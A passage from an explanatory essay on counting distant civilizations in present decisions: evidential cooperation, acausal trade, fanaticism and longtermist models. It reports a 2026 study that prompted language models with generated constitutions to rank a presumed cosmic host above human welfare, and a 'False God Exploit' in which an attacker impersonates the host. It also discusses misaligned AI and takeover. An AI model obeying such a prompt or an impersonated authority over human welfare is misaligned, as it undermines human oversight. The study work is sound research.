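|---|---|---|
| Her own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| 9,999 agents with her values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| 990,000 agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Sharing is the better choice, almost entirely because of her influence on agents who want other things. If that influence were half as large, sharing would bring in only about $15 and she should keep the dollar. The break-even ratio is again about a third.

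The agents we help can be different from the ones who help us. Nguyen and Aldred describe a circle of three similar agents in which nobody can repay her own benefactor. Each still has reason to give, because her giving is evidence that the agent who can help her will give too. A civilization therefore doesn't have to identify its partners. It can help agents who reason as it does and expect that some of them can help it.

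### How ECL differs from acausal trade

In acausal trade, A does something for B only because A predicts that B would do something in return. Each party has to model the other, perhaps by simulating it, and makes its own behaviour depend on what it predicts. Bostrom's argument describes such conditional behaviour in a civilization that would run its nature reserves according to how species like ours treat animals. Under ECL, each agent helps unconditionally and treats its own choice as evidence that similar agents are helping. An extortionist has to make its behaviour depend on ours, so ECL alone gives it no way to threaten us.

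A trader wants to learn as much as possible about its partner and to verify that it is cooperating, but for ECL some knowledge is a handicap. Someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) can influence only what she hasn't yet learned. If we already knew that a distant civilization had been generous, our own generosity would be no further evidence of it.

Some participants in the discussion of Nguyen and Aldred's answers doubt that the distinction between ECL and acausal trade is sharp. One of them quotes Oesterheld's remark that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents' knowledge already implies that their decisions are correlated. The same commenter imagines two agents who are alike until one of them discovers ECL, which may break the correlation. Before cooperating, that agent must ask whether the other's reasoning still matches hers, including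 any reasoning about correlation, and this begins to look like the modelling that traders do. ECL still requires less detail, since it needs only a general view of how minds like ours decide, while a trade needs a model of a particular partner.

### Caring more about other people's values

Finnveden thinks our successors will be better placed than we are to practise evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), because they will know more about which values are common in the universe and will be the ones deciding what to do with space. But he thinks ECL already changes how much we should care about the universe-wide values of other humans, evolved aliens and AIs.

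ECL gives people a reason to put less effort into contests with each other that one side must lose. Suppose a supporter of faction A can either fight faction B for influence or work on something both want, such as preventing a catastrophe. On some distant planet, a supporter of B probably faces the same choice between fighting A and working on the shared goal. If the A supporter works on the shared goal, A loses a little influence here. But her choice is evidence that B's supporters elsewhere are doing the same, which gives A some influence there and advances the shared goal in both places.

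Finnveden doubts that this kind of cooperation matters much for the rivalry between AI companies or between the United States and China, because those are not mainly conflicts over universe-wide values. He thinks it is more useful among people who think about the far future, some of whom want to make that future very good while others mainly want to prevent suffering. He suggests that the two groups avoid harming each other's projects and that people choose their work partly by what they are good at. He is unsure how strong the effect is, but guesses that each group should care at least 10 per cent as much about the other's values as about its own.

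ECL could also favour work against suffering. If positive visions of the future depend on peculiarities of human nature, many more aliens may share our concern about suffering than our idea of a good life. Finnveden gives an example in which ten times as many agents share the concern, but their choices correlate half as strongly with ours. Reducing suffering would then be five times as valuable as before.

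### Aliens and distant AIs

For aliens, Finnveden built a model in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and those of a randomly chosen civilization. Without ECL, a benefit to that civilization is worth *f* times the same benefit to our own values. ECL multiplies this by

$$1 + \frac{1-f}{f} \times \frac{b}{a},$$

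where *b*/*a* is how strongly our choices correlate with those of agents who don't share our values, relative to those who do.

To estimate *f*, Finnveden gives himself a one in three chance of having simple values, such as maximizing pleasure, which a third of civilizations might share. Otherwise he expects to have complex values, with an overlap of only 10 per cent. This makes *f* about 18 per cent on average. He guesses that *b*/*a* is a third, though he feels "pretty clueless" about it. The multiplier is then about 2.5, which raises the worth of a benefit to a random alien civilization from 18 per cent of a benefit to our own values to about 45 per cent. He calls his inputs "terrible" and settles on a range of 1.5 to 10 for the multiplier.

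The multiplier is largest for people whose values overlap least with aliens'. With the same correlations, it would be 1.3 for someone with a 50 per cent overlap and about 17 for someone with a 2 per cent overlap.

If alien values count for more, it is less bad for aliens to get the space that humanity would have used. Finnveden estimates that a third of the space we could reach first would otherwise stay empty, and supposes a one in three chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth. Multiplying these gives about 10 per cent, so preventing extinction from causes other than AI would keep at least about a tenth of its value, the same limit MacAskill suggested to Riché. Its value would fall that far only if we valued alien aims as highly as our own, and Finnveden would be surprised if ECL took us even halfway there. He thinks preventing such extinctions probably keeps at least half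 its value.

He is more doubtful about misaligned AIs on other planets. Their minds and the decisions they face are probably less like ours than those of evolved aliens, so our choices are weaker evidence of theirs. He doesn't expect such AIs to greatly outnumber civilizations with evolved values, and he concludes that including them would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations in general. He also doesn't think ECL significantly reduces the value of alignment work. If distant AIs that practise ECL wanted the same things as an AI that took over Earth, it might be slightly good for that AI to get what it wanted, but this would offset very little of the harm from the takeover.

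### Shaping an AI that may turn out misaligned

Finnveden's multiplier applies mainly to work on how an AI from Earth would treat other civilizations if humans failed to align it. Developers could try to avoid making AIs that are spiteful or unwilling to compromise, and to prevent rash early decisions, such as those in a "commitment race", where each party hurries to commit to a tough demand before the other does. An AI with these safeguards might still be a disaster for humans, but it would be less dangerous to other civilizations.

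Nguyen and Aldred give similar advice. They want future AI systems to cooperate with other value systems, whether or not the AI systems are aligned with us, because this would probably benefit many distant agents even if we can't tell who they are. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* adds that some morally good traits might be no harder to train into an AI than obedience. This is close to Bostrom's good cosmic citizen, but the argument needs only agents who pursue their own values and recognise that others decide as they do, not a cosmic host or norms.

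A misaligned AI that accepted ECL might also treat humans better. Finnveden suggests that it could leave humanity a solar system, hoping to benefit from the cooperation of some distant agents who want young civilizations to survive. By Ord's count, that would be a negligible share of what the AI could reach. But those agents would have to want our survival more than anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources.

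Other ideas are much less certain. Engineers might try to give an AI fallback goals that distant misaligned AIs would approve of, but Finnveden finds it very hard to tell which changes would help and which would harm. He suggests that it may be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent, because an unwise commitment could be impossible to undo. A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's answers thinks it unlikely that anyone will solve decision theory in time to specify it by hand, and would prefer an AI that can work out such questions itself. Nguyen largely agreed, and gave the lack of exciting ideas for interventions as one reason for not being "all in" on ECL.

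### If only causes count

Anyone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can reject the case for such cooperation, since helping a civilization we can never reach does not cause it to help us. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that CDT has a lot of academic support but don't think anyone should be nearly certain of it.

One case against causal decision theory (CDT) comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Let P be the claim that the distant past already determined that you will now take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT recommends Bet 1 because you can't change the past, and Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off than Bet 2 whether or not P is true. But if you take Bet 1, you can be confident that P is false and you have lost $1. If you take Bet 2, you can be confident that P is true and you have won $1. Some philosophers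 deny that this is a genuine decision.

EDT also has a standard problem case, in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. The usual reply is that a person who already feels the desire learns nothing more about her genes by smoking. That reply could also weaken ECL, because someone who already knows how she is inclined to reason may learn little about aliens from the choice that follows. A defender can answer that she doesn't know where her reasoning leads until she finishes it, and that the result is then new evidence about anyone who reasons the same way.

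People who are undecided between EDT and CDT could treat ECL as a wager on EDT, much as Riché does when he counts copies. Nguyen and Aldred accept that this would be Pascal's mugging for someone almost certain of CDT. But they deny that having only a small influence on each agent is a problem in itself, and they quote an analogy from Oesterheld. If a box holds a million balls and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, you can be confident it contains quite a few blue ones. The analogy fails if our influences on different agents aren't independent, and we probably influence nobody but might influence everyone.

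### Whether alien minds decide as we do

A more damaging objection is that the ratio may be wrong even if EDT is right. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Suppose the correlation with agents who have other values is a twentieth as strong. In the example with two million civilizations, giving up one unit would then be worthwhile only if it produced more than 20 units for someone else, so three would be far too few.

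Finnveden sees arguments on both sides of whether accepting ECL is better evidence of what others will do if they share one's values. The case for ECL is almost the same whatever one's values are, so accepting it should be about equally good evidence about those who don't share them. But any real decision probably gives the strongest evidence about agents who are especially similar to the person making it, and shared values may be part of that similarity.

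We may also be able to use only a little of the correlation between our decisions and those of aliens. If you donate to charity out of kindness, that may be evidence that kind aliens are generous too. But if you donate because of ECL, your decision is mainly evidence about agents who also accept ECL. Nguyen and Aldred hope to include very different agents by describing the choice abstractly. Everyone who considers ECL can ask whether to commit to helping the others who do, even if a human and an alien would carry out that commitment in completely different ways. A commenter calls this a huge crux and is not convinced. The abstract approach requires aliens to arrive at the same question, to be in a similar position when they answer it, and to be able to make a binding commitment.

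Nguyen personally thinks the ratio is high enough for ECL to matter, although the explainer takes no position and calls the question highly contested. Nobody has a way to measure it. Even if the ratio is low, it could still justify favours that take very few resources. A civilization that already has nearly everything it wants in its own region loses little by using a little spare capacity for someone else's values, and those values may gain a great deal from it. So DiGiovanni's objection is much stronger against giving up a large share of our resources than against avoiding pointless harm to others.

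### Guessing what they want

Nobody can deduce the detailed values of an unseen civilization, and a gift that doesn't fit those values is wasted. In the example with two million civilizations, if only half of all gifts benefited their recipients, the average benefit would fall from three units to 1.5. The ratio of correlations would then have to be above two-thirds instead of a third.

Finnveden, like Nguyen and Aldred, replies that rough guesses may be good enough. Aliens probably prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbours to aggressive ones. Finnveden adds that humans provide useful evidence, because if some people hold a universe-wide value, we know that evolved minds sometimes come to hold it. We can then promote that value by supporting those people or listening to their advice. Much of the advice concerns the character of AI systems because an AI that is willing to cooperate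 can wait until it knows more about what others want.

### Agreeing on a fair deal without talking

Even agents who know each other's values have to settle how much each will give. Finnveden imagines two equally large groups of agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Each agent in the paperclip group can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, and each agent in the staple group can make one paperclip by giving up one staple. As before, each agent's choice shifts the others in its own group by 20 points and those in the other group by 10.

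For every paperclip that one group gives up, it needs more than two in return, and the other group gains only if it provides fewer than three. Any number between two and three would benefit both, but they can't discuss which to choose. Counting one paperclip as equal to one staple and splitting the gains evenly gives about 2.67, but counting them as equal is arbitrary because neither group cares about the other's product.

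In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) argues against choosing a compromise implicitly by putting everyone's values on a common scale. He proposes the Nash bargaining solution as a possible focal point, an option that agents might all pick because it stands out. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and it doesn't change if either side measures its gains in different units. In this example, it gives 2.5 paperclips. Treutlein also shows that it is a "dependency equilibrium", in which each agent does as well as it can, given what its own choice indicates about the others.

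The agents don't need to agree exactly, since both groups still gain if one works with 2.67 and the other with 2.5. But they have little room for error. If the correlation between the groups fell from 10 points to 8, no deal would be possible, because the paperclip group would gain only if it received more than 2.5 paperclips and the staple group only if it provided fewer than 2.4. Treutlein finds that the gains also shrink as agents become less confident that the other side exists.

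A deal can also benefit everyone who makes it but harm someone else. In another of Finnveden's examples, two agents can each press a button that gives the other $3 but costs the presser and a third agent $1 each. If both press, each gains $2 and the third agent loses $2. The third agent can't offer the other two anything that would make them stop, and would prefer that nobody had thought of ECL. Finnveden doesn't know how to write a general rule for such cases.

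## A 2026 test of language models told to respect cosmic norms

Bostrom wants developers to build a superintelligence that respects cosmic norms, and Finnveden hopes that even a misaligned AI would cooperate with distant civilizations. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in March 2026, reports a test of existing language models that were given values of this kind. Each model received a written "constitution", a document that sets out what an AI should value and which values come first. The model then had to choose between human welfare, reduced suffering and the presumed wishes of a cosmic host.

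The study is an exploratory test of whether instructions can change which values a model puts first. It can't show whether a host exists or what the host wants.

### How the constitutions were made

The author began with 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Six "delegates" then proposed a change to every clause, which makes 222 amendments. Each delegate was a language model that argued from a summary of one philosophical outlook. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists the six:

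- a Kantian, who asks whether everyone could follow the same rule;
- a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results;
- a contractualist, who looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject;
- a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do;
- a follower of the Kyoto School, a Japanese philosophical tradition;
- a delegate for the cosmic host, who argued for norms between civilizations that never interact.

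Another language model merged the amendments into a single text of about 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). It produced one version assuming a 10 per cent chance that a cosmic host with norms exists, and another assuming 90 per cent. The website calls this number the host delegate's voting weight, but a probability and a voting weight are different, since someone could be nearly certain that a host exists and still give its delegate few votes.

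As the author expected, the 90 per cent version gives human welfare much less weight than the 10 per cent version does. It relies heavily on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and strictly prioritises preventing severe suffering over everything else.

Another version leaves out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and keeps only advice about how to decide. It tells the model to choose as if it were setting a policy for all agents, to keep its commitments, and to follow only rules it could want everyone to follow.

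Language models also wrote the 30 test scenarios, based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. Many of the scenarios set enormous stakes against harm to a smaller group of humans. The model being tested had to say which of the three answers it ranked first and which last. The author left out a fourth answer, which favoured following the proper procedure.

### Which models changed their answers

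The table shows how many percentage points more often each model put the host's answer first than it did without a constitution. One scenario in 30 equals about three points.

| Model | 90 per cent version | Decision theory only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 17 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 12 | 26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct (open model) | 7 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3 | 6 |

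Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro put the host's answer first 18 per cent of the time. That rose to 35 per cent with the constitution that sets the host's probability at 90 per cent, and fell to about 3 per cent with the one that sets it at 10 per cent. Both constitutions discuss the host, so cosmic vocabulary alone can't explain why the rate rose with one and fell with the other. But the 10 per cent version also gives human welfare more weight, and Gemini may have been responding to that instead of to the host's probability.

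The author's most interesting claim is that Gemini responds to the decision theory in these documents. The evidence is that Gemini moved further towards the host's answer when the constitution contained no cosmic content. However, that version also dropped the rule about suffering, as the author points out, and the material on human welfare. Removing support for the two competing answers might have been enough to make Gemini choose the host's answer more often, regardless of the remaining text. The author suggests checking this with a constitution of the same length and layout but with the reasoning scrambled. If Gemini moves just as far with that version, it was probably not following the argument in the original.

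Google retired Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026, so the author repeated part of the test on its successor. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned less towards the host both without a constitution and with the 90 per cent version, and it more often chose human welfare and less suffering. Its shift under the 90 per cent version was five points smaller than its predecessor's, a difference of only one or two scenarios, and its shift under the decision-theory version was almost the same.

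The same constitution affected three Claude models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. Without a constitution, it favoured human welfare in 53 per cent of its answers, less suffering in 40 per cent and the host in 7 per cent, and the 90 per cent version changed its answer in about one scenario. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, chose human welfare 18 percentage points less often. Most of those answers shifted to reducing suffering, and about four points went to the host. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose human welfare 14 points less often, and most of those answers shifted to the host.

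OpenAI's GPT-5.1 focused strongly on suffering from the start, and it chose the host's answer less often with the 90 per cent version than without it. GPT-5.4 also focused on suffering, and it was the model most opposed to the host in the author's comparison of last-ranked answers.

The author suspects that Opus 4.6 may be hard to move because of how Anthropic trained it. Unlike the constitutions in this study, a developer's own constitution is trained directly into the model, as the legal research organisation LawAI explains. According to LawAI, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a stand-alone document of this kind. Gemini may therefore have had weaker built-in commitments for a prompt to overcome, though nobody has tested this explanation.

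### The Empathy Engine

In one scenario, the Empathy Engine, the 90 per cent version made models less likely to favour the host. The engine supports cosmic coordination, but running it involves intense suffering for trillions of simulated beings. The host's answer is to keep it running, and models with no constitution tended to choose that answer. With the 90 per cent version, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and one form of the open model Qwen3 switched to the answer that reduces suffering.

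Their explanations mostly cite the rule about suffering. The constitution tells a model to cooperate with the host but to prevent severe suffering first, and in this scenario it can't do both. The models that switched treated the second instruction as a limit on the first. At least four of the 30 scenarios seem especially sensitive to this rule, so a model's score for favouring the host partly measures how it handles a conflict within the constitution.

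The author tested two versions of Qwen3, one that writes out its reasoning before answering and one that doesn't. The version without written reasoning kept the engine running. The reasoning version wrote that if similar agents everywhere accepted torture as a side effect, they would destroy the basis for cosmic coordination. This is a good argument by the standards of ECL, because an agent that tolerates such suffering is a poor partner for the many agents who care about preventing it. But it is only one answer to one scenario, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

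The scenario's labels are also questionable because nobody knows what a cosmic host would want. "The host's answer" is whatever the language model that wrote the scenario assumed it would be. The earlier essay's list of possible cosmic norms includes minimising extreme suffering. The models that shut down the engine were following that norm, but the study counts them as moving away from the host.

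### Questions about decision theory

The author used a second test to find out whether models were reasoning about cooperation without contact or just reacting to talk of aliens. It consists of 81 questions about variants of Newcomb's problem, which Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. In the original problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what the predictor has already done.

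With the 90 per cent constitution, answers moved towards EDT by 29 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 20 for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, 12 for Opus 4.5 and six for GPT-5.1. The two Gemini models had also shifted a great deal towards the host in the scenarios, which fits the author's idea that decision theory is part of the explanation.

But the constitution argues for ECL, which depends on EDT, so a model that simply obeyed the document would also give more EDT answers. Opus 4.5 moved 12 points towards EDT but only four towards the host, so a model can apparently accept more of the decision theory without concluding that it should put the host first. This is coherent because ECL recommends helping agents who reason similarly and doesn't require obeying a dominant power.

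The open models gave weaker results. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 improved mainly on a question that tests whether a model recognises EDT. OLMo's instruct model moved towards CDT, although it had moved towards the host in the scenarios, and its reasoning version often produced no clear answer. The author therefore doubts that OLMo was following the argument in the constitutions.

### What the models wrote in conversation

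The author also recorded 12 conversations. In some, two copies of one model discussed Bostrom's paper for 40 turns. In others, Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 held a panel discussion, usually with a constitution in the prompt.

The models criticized the cosmic host better than they defended it. In a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the author told one to be slightly more sympathetic to the idea, but by about turn 22 it had essentially adopted the other's objections. Both ended up insisting on human oversight and distrusting outside authorities. Anthropic trains its models to support human oversight, so this outcome is little evidence that the critics are right, and the objections have to be judged on their merits.

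Opus 4.1's objection was that appealing to the cosmic host is a way to avoid politics. People disagree about what superintelligence should be for, and such an appeal can hide that disagreement behind an authority nobody can question. This is a reasonable warning about how people might use Bostrom's idea, but it isn't evidence about whether a host exists.

Opus 4.1 also objected to treating simulators and aliens as one authority. Deferring to powerful aliens could simply be prudent, but discovering that we live in a simulation would change our whole picture of reality, and we would have to work out what our values meant there. The simulators might expect us to do this ourselves, so obeying them could be the wrong response even if they had every right to set rules.

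Gemini described a "False God Exploit", a weakness that deference would create in an AI. Presumably, an attacker could pose as the host and give the AI orders. This seems the most practical of the objections, because it applies whether or not a host exists. Nobody can authenticate a message from the host, and the sender of a hostile radio signal of the kind Turchin describes could easily claim to be the host.

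Gemini also objected that Bostrom is betting humanity's future on the hypothesis that "the universe is a polite society". An AI trained to expect cooperative neighbours might advertise its location and offer to trade in a universe where hiding is the safest policy. Gemini added that the best behaviour towards civilizations we might meet could differ from the best behaviour towards those we never will, so an AI might be unable to suit both. But Bostrom's good cosmic citizen doesn't have to broadcast anything, and an AI can be willing to cooperate while staying quiet.

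In the panel, Opus 4.6 called the 90 per cent constitution an "impossible job description", because it requires abilities that nobody can verify a system has. Gemini accused the other two models of "moral laundering", meaning that they made a radical document sound tame. It also said the constitution was too dangerous to deploy.

The results of these exchanges depended a good deal on the set-up. Two copies of Gemini that had only a summary of Bostrom's paper agreed that humanity should hide like a submarine. Two copies that had the full paper ended in disagreement. One argued that humanity should be visible like a lighthouse, and the other that it should be inconspicuous like moss. When the three models talked for 60 turns without a moderator, they drifted from cosmic cooperation to the design of institutions, even though they had been given the 90 per cent constitution. A panel without any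 constitution never raised cooperation with distant civilizations.

Gemini also misread its instructions. In two panels that used the 10 per cent constitution, it claimed the document expressed 90 per cent confidence in the host, while the other models quoted the correct figure back to it. It corrected itself in one panel but never in the other, where it accused the other models of "hallucinating a more comfortable document". The author could not reproduce the error on 25 March and doesn't know what caused it. Gemini's scenario answers had moved sharply away from the host under the same constitution, so it probably did not make this mistake there.

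### Instructions, training and newer models

Most of the scenario results come from three runs per condition, and a few from only one. More runs would reduce random variation, but the design would still be circular, because language models wrote the constitutions and scenarios and sometimes helped interpret the answers. The scenarios also resemble fiction that models have seen in training, so a model that appears to be making a moral choice may be continuing a familiar story.

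Putting a constitution in the prompt also tests something different from training a model on it. Values the developer has already trained into the model can override the prompt, so Opus 4.6's resistance doesn't show that Anthropic would find it hard to train a model that favoured the host. Gemini's response also doesn't show that it would keep such values in a long task, or when someone argued against them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists two next steps that would help: training a small model on one of the constitutions, and replacing the stories with a game in which the model's decisions have consequences.

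*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* includes follow-up projects that have begun some of this work. In some, models play games such as the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but either one loses out by cooperating alone. Another project tries to find and alter the internal activity that distinguishes EDT from CDT reasoning in a smaller Qwen3 model. The author considers this kind of intervention the strongest test of the main claim. If strengthening EDT reasoning in a model also made it favour the host, that would be much better evidence than a change in its answers after reading a document.

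Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June have since set new records on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 responded very differently to the same constitution, so the March figures are a poor guide to how these newer models would respond.

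## What weight these stakeholders should carry in decisions made now

The proposals for taking other civilizations into account disagree about which of them matter and why, so they bear on different present decisions.

| Proposal | Who counts | Why they count | What has to be true | Present decision it would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting cosmic norms | Powerful civilizations, simulators or gods | Their norms may bind us, or they may affect our interests | A host exists, it has norms, and an AI could discover them | What character to give a superintelligence, and which kinds of pause to avoid |
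| Avoiding displacement | Civilizations that hold space, arrive later or might yet evolve | Expansion from Earth could harm them or take their share | Others are within reach, and something from Earth expands | How much to limit expansion, and how much risk of misaligned AI to accept |
| Substitution | Everyone equally, with other civilizations as possible replacements for ours | Value counts the same whoever produces it | Others would use most of the space, about as well as we would | Whether to work on preventing extinction or on alignment |
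| Cooperation without contact | Distant agents who decide as we do | Our choices are evidence of theirs | Evidential decision theory is right, and alien choices correlate with ours | How an AI should treat other value systems, even if it turns out misaligned |

All four proposals favour a cooperative AI that needs few resources. Such an AI would suit a cosmic host, leave room for latecomers and help distant partners. Even a misaligned AI would do less damage if it wanted little space, because better civilizations could use the rest. The proposals also give reasons to avoid irreversible choices, since nobody knows yet which norms, neighbours or partners exist.

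This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because most of the proposals assume a large world with many advanced minds, and their supporters read one another's work. Bostrom, for example, thanks Finnveden, Aldred, MacAskill and Ćirković for comments on his draft.

The proposals differ on speed, survival and expansion. Bostrom thinks a host would dislike delays that raise the chance that humanity never builds superintelligence, but someone worried about displacement can accept them calmly. Riché gives preventing extinction a lower priority than the others do because he expects other civilizations to replace humanity.

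In the 2019 simulation, humanity could expand to five in every 100 galaxies before anyone else. Latecomers would use 3.2 of those five if humanity did not. Bostrom's guess about a common pool suggests taking all five and later placing them under cosmic norms. Concern for latecomers suggests leaving them the 3.2. On the substitution view, it hardly matters who uses the 3.2 unless humanity would use them much better or worse than the latecomers.

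### Very small probabilities and very large stakes

A common objection to planning for the distant future is that even a tiny probability can decide what we should do if it is multiplied by a large enough number. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) examines how far this objection applies to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should mainly determine what we do now.

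He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on dangerous pathogens would slightly raise the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years. The long-run value of the research is

$$EV = p\int_0^{t_f}\bigl(v_e + v_s\,n(t)\bigr)\,e^{-rt}\,dt,$$

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *v*<sub>e</sub> is the yearly value of civilization on Earth, *v*<sub>s</sub> is the yearly value per settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars that humanity has settled by time *t*. The clock starts a thousand years from now and stops at *t*<sub>f</sub>, when the last stars burn out.

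The factor *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> is the chance that nothing has cancelled the benefit after *t* years, where *r* is the yearly rate of events that would cancel it. A later catastrophe would cancel it by destroying the civilization the research saved. The arrival of another civilization would also cancel it, because the region would then be inhabited whether or not humanity had survived.

Tarsney chooses cautious numbers. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, its chance of survival would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He also assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people.

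With these numbers, the research beats the supplements if fewer than about 1.35 cancelling events occur every 10,000 years. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the limit is 1.2 events every 100 million years, which is much harder to meet.

If humanity spreads through space, the existence of other civilizations would not by itself reverse the result. Tarsney thinks that a civilization that could replace ours, whether from space or from a new species on Earth, would appear at most about once in a million years. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, humanity meets its neighbours later still. At Tarsney's rate, the research would be worth about 47 million times as much as the supplements if nothing else cancelled the benefit. So Riché's argument may change which long-term project is best, but in Tarsney's model it does not make the supplements a better use of money than the research.

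However, nobody knows the rate of cancelling events, or whether humanity will settle space at all. Tarsney therefore gives settlement only a one in a thousand chance, and gives the same chance to the rate being as low as one event in a million years. The research still comes out about 47 times better. If he adds a one in a million chance that each star will support enormous numbers of digital minds, the research comes out more than 100 billion times better. Most of its value may then depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup> or less. He concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal, and that longtermism may require being willing to act on such small probabilities.

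### Is it a mistake to follow tiny probabilities?

Philosophers call this willingness fanaticism. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of a large enough good to the certainty of a modest one. Most people find this unreasonable, but *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that the alternatives are worse.

Suppose a preference between two gambles should stay the same when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument explains that a person who accepts this and rejects fanaticism must sometimes make the strange choice of a chance at 0.0000001 units of value over a very slightly lower chance at any payoff, however vast.

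Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. The same would presumably apply to events in distant galaxies. Rejecting fanaticism therefore might not keep aliens out of our decisions, because the right choice could still depend on how well they are doing.

A summary of another paper by Tarsney, "Against Anti-Fanaticism", describes a middle ground called permissivism. On this view, a person need not rank the long shot above or below the certain but modest benefit, and may reasonably choose either. That would allow people to spend some effort on distant civilizations without requiring everyone to.

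*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a rule that forbids an option only if another option stochastically dominates it, so the rule does not rely on average payoffs. Option A stochastically dominates option B if A gives at least as high a chance as B of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance for at least one level. Taken alone, a tiny chance of a vast good does not dominate a small certain good, because the certain good is more likely to provide at least a little value.

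The comparison can change when people count all the value in the universe and are very unsure how much there already is. Adding a small certain good then barely changes the chance that the total reaches any given level. Tarsney estimates that a sufficiently large long shot dominates when roughly

$$p > \frac{s}{IQR},$$

where *p* is its chance of success, *s* is the size of the certain good, and *IQR* is the width of the middle half of the range of totals one considers possible. In his example, this requires a range more than 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> times as large as the benefit of the supplements. He doubts that our uncertainty is clearly that great, and regards the case as borderline.

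Other civilizations could easily make the range that wide. By his own modest figures, a civilization that filled a galaxy like ours would produce 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> such benefits in about three days. So a utilitarian who gave even odds that one such civilization exists would have a range far wider than his argument requires. Uncertainty about aliens would then strengthen the case for long shots in general, including those unrelated to aliens. The approximation requires a smooth spread of possible totals, and it gives no clear answer if the universe contains infinite value.

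### How small the probabilities are

Even the most pessimistic estimate by Sandberg and colleagues gives a 15 per cent chance that other civilizations exist in the observable universe, and they very likely exist somewhere if space is infinite. The low probabilities come from later steps in the argument, such as whether anything we do now will affect those civilizations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of other civilizations within reach and a 10 per cent chance that an AI from Earth expands among them. Suppose also that a cooperative trait that a developer trains today has a 1 per cent chance of surviving in that AI, and then a 10 per cent chance of making the AI spare civilizations it would otherwise have harmed. The chance that the developer's choice matters to them is

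$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. That is 500 million times as large as the *p* in Tarsney's example, and people routinely take precautions against risks of this size. But a claim that the AI should follow some particular cosmic norm also depends on Bostrom's chain of premises, which reduces the probability further, and for most specific rules nobody can say by how much.

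### Not knowing whether an action helps or harms

An action could also harm the civilizations it is meant to help. Tarsney gives several reasons to doubt long-range predictions. Expert forecasts of politics and economics sometimes do little better than chance, and they become less accurate over longer periods. Small causes can have large effects in complex systems. Hardly anyone has correctly predicted the effects of their choices even a few centuries ahead. Predictions about aliens are harder still, because there are no past cases to learn from.

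Suppose training an AI to claim many galaxies would turn out either 1,000 units better or 1,000 units worse for everyone affected. For example, the AI might keep the peace among latecomers, or it might refuse to share. If the chance of the good result could reasonably be anything from 45 to 55 per cent, the expected value could be anything from −100 to 100. A guaranteed benefit of five units to people on Earth is too small to settle whether the plan is good overall.

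One response is to choose the midpoint, treat the distant effects as cancelling out, and base the decision on the five units. Another is to accept that the options can't be compared. Tarsney sets this dispute aside by assuming that a rational person assigns a precise probability to every possibility.

This ignorance affects some of the proposals' advice much more than the rest. Bostrom finds it very unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would give it a character that the host prefers. It is much harder to see how a spiteful AI could be better for other civilizations than a peaceful one. The advice on character therefore deserves more weight than the advice on speed or on claiming galaxies.

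Tarsney also points out that a change matters in the long run only if it persists and would not have come about later anyway. He suspects that reforms of values and institutions do worse on both counts than preventing extinction. A sentence about aliens in today's AI guidelines could disappear in the next version, or a wiser civilization might have added it later without our help. Distant stakeholders therefore matter most when an AI's values may become fixed, or when someone is about to launch a probe that nobody can recall.

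### The claims of people and animals on Earth

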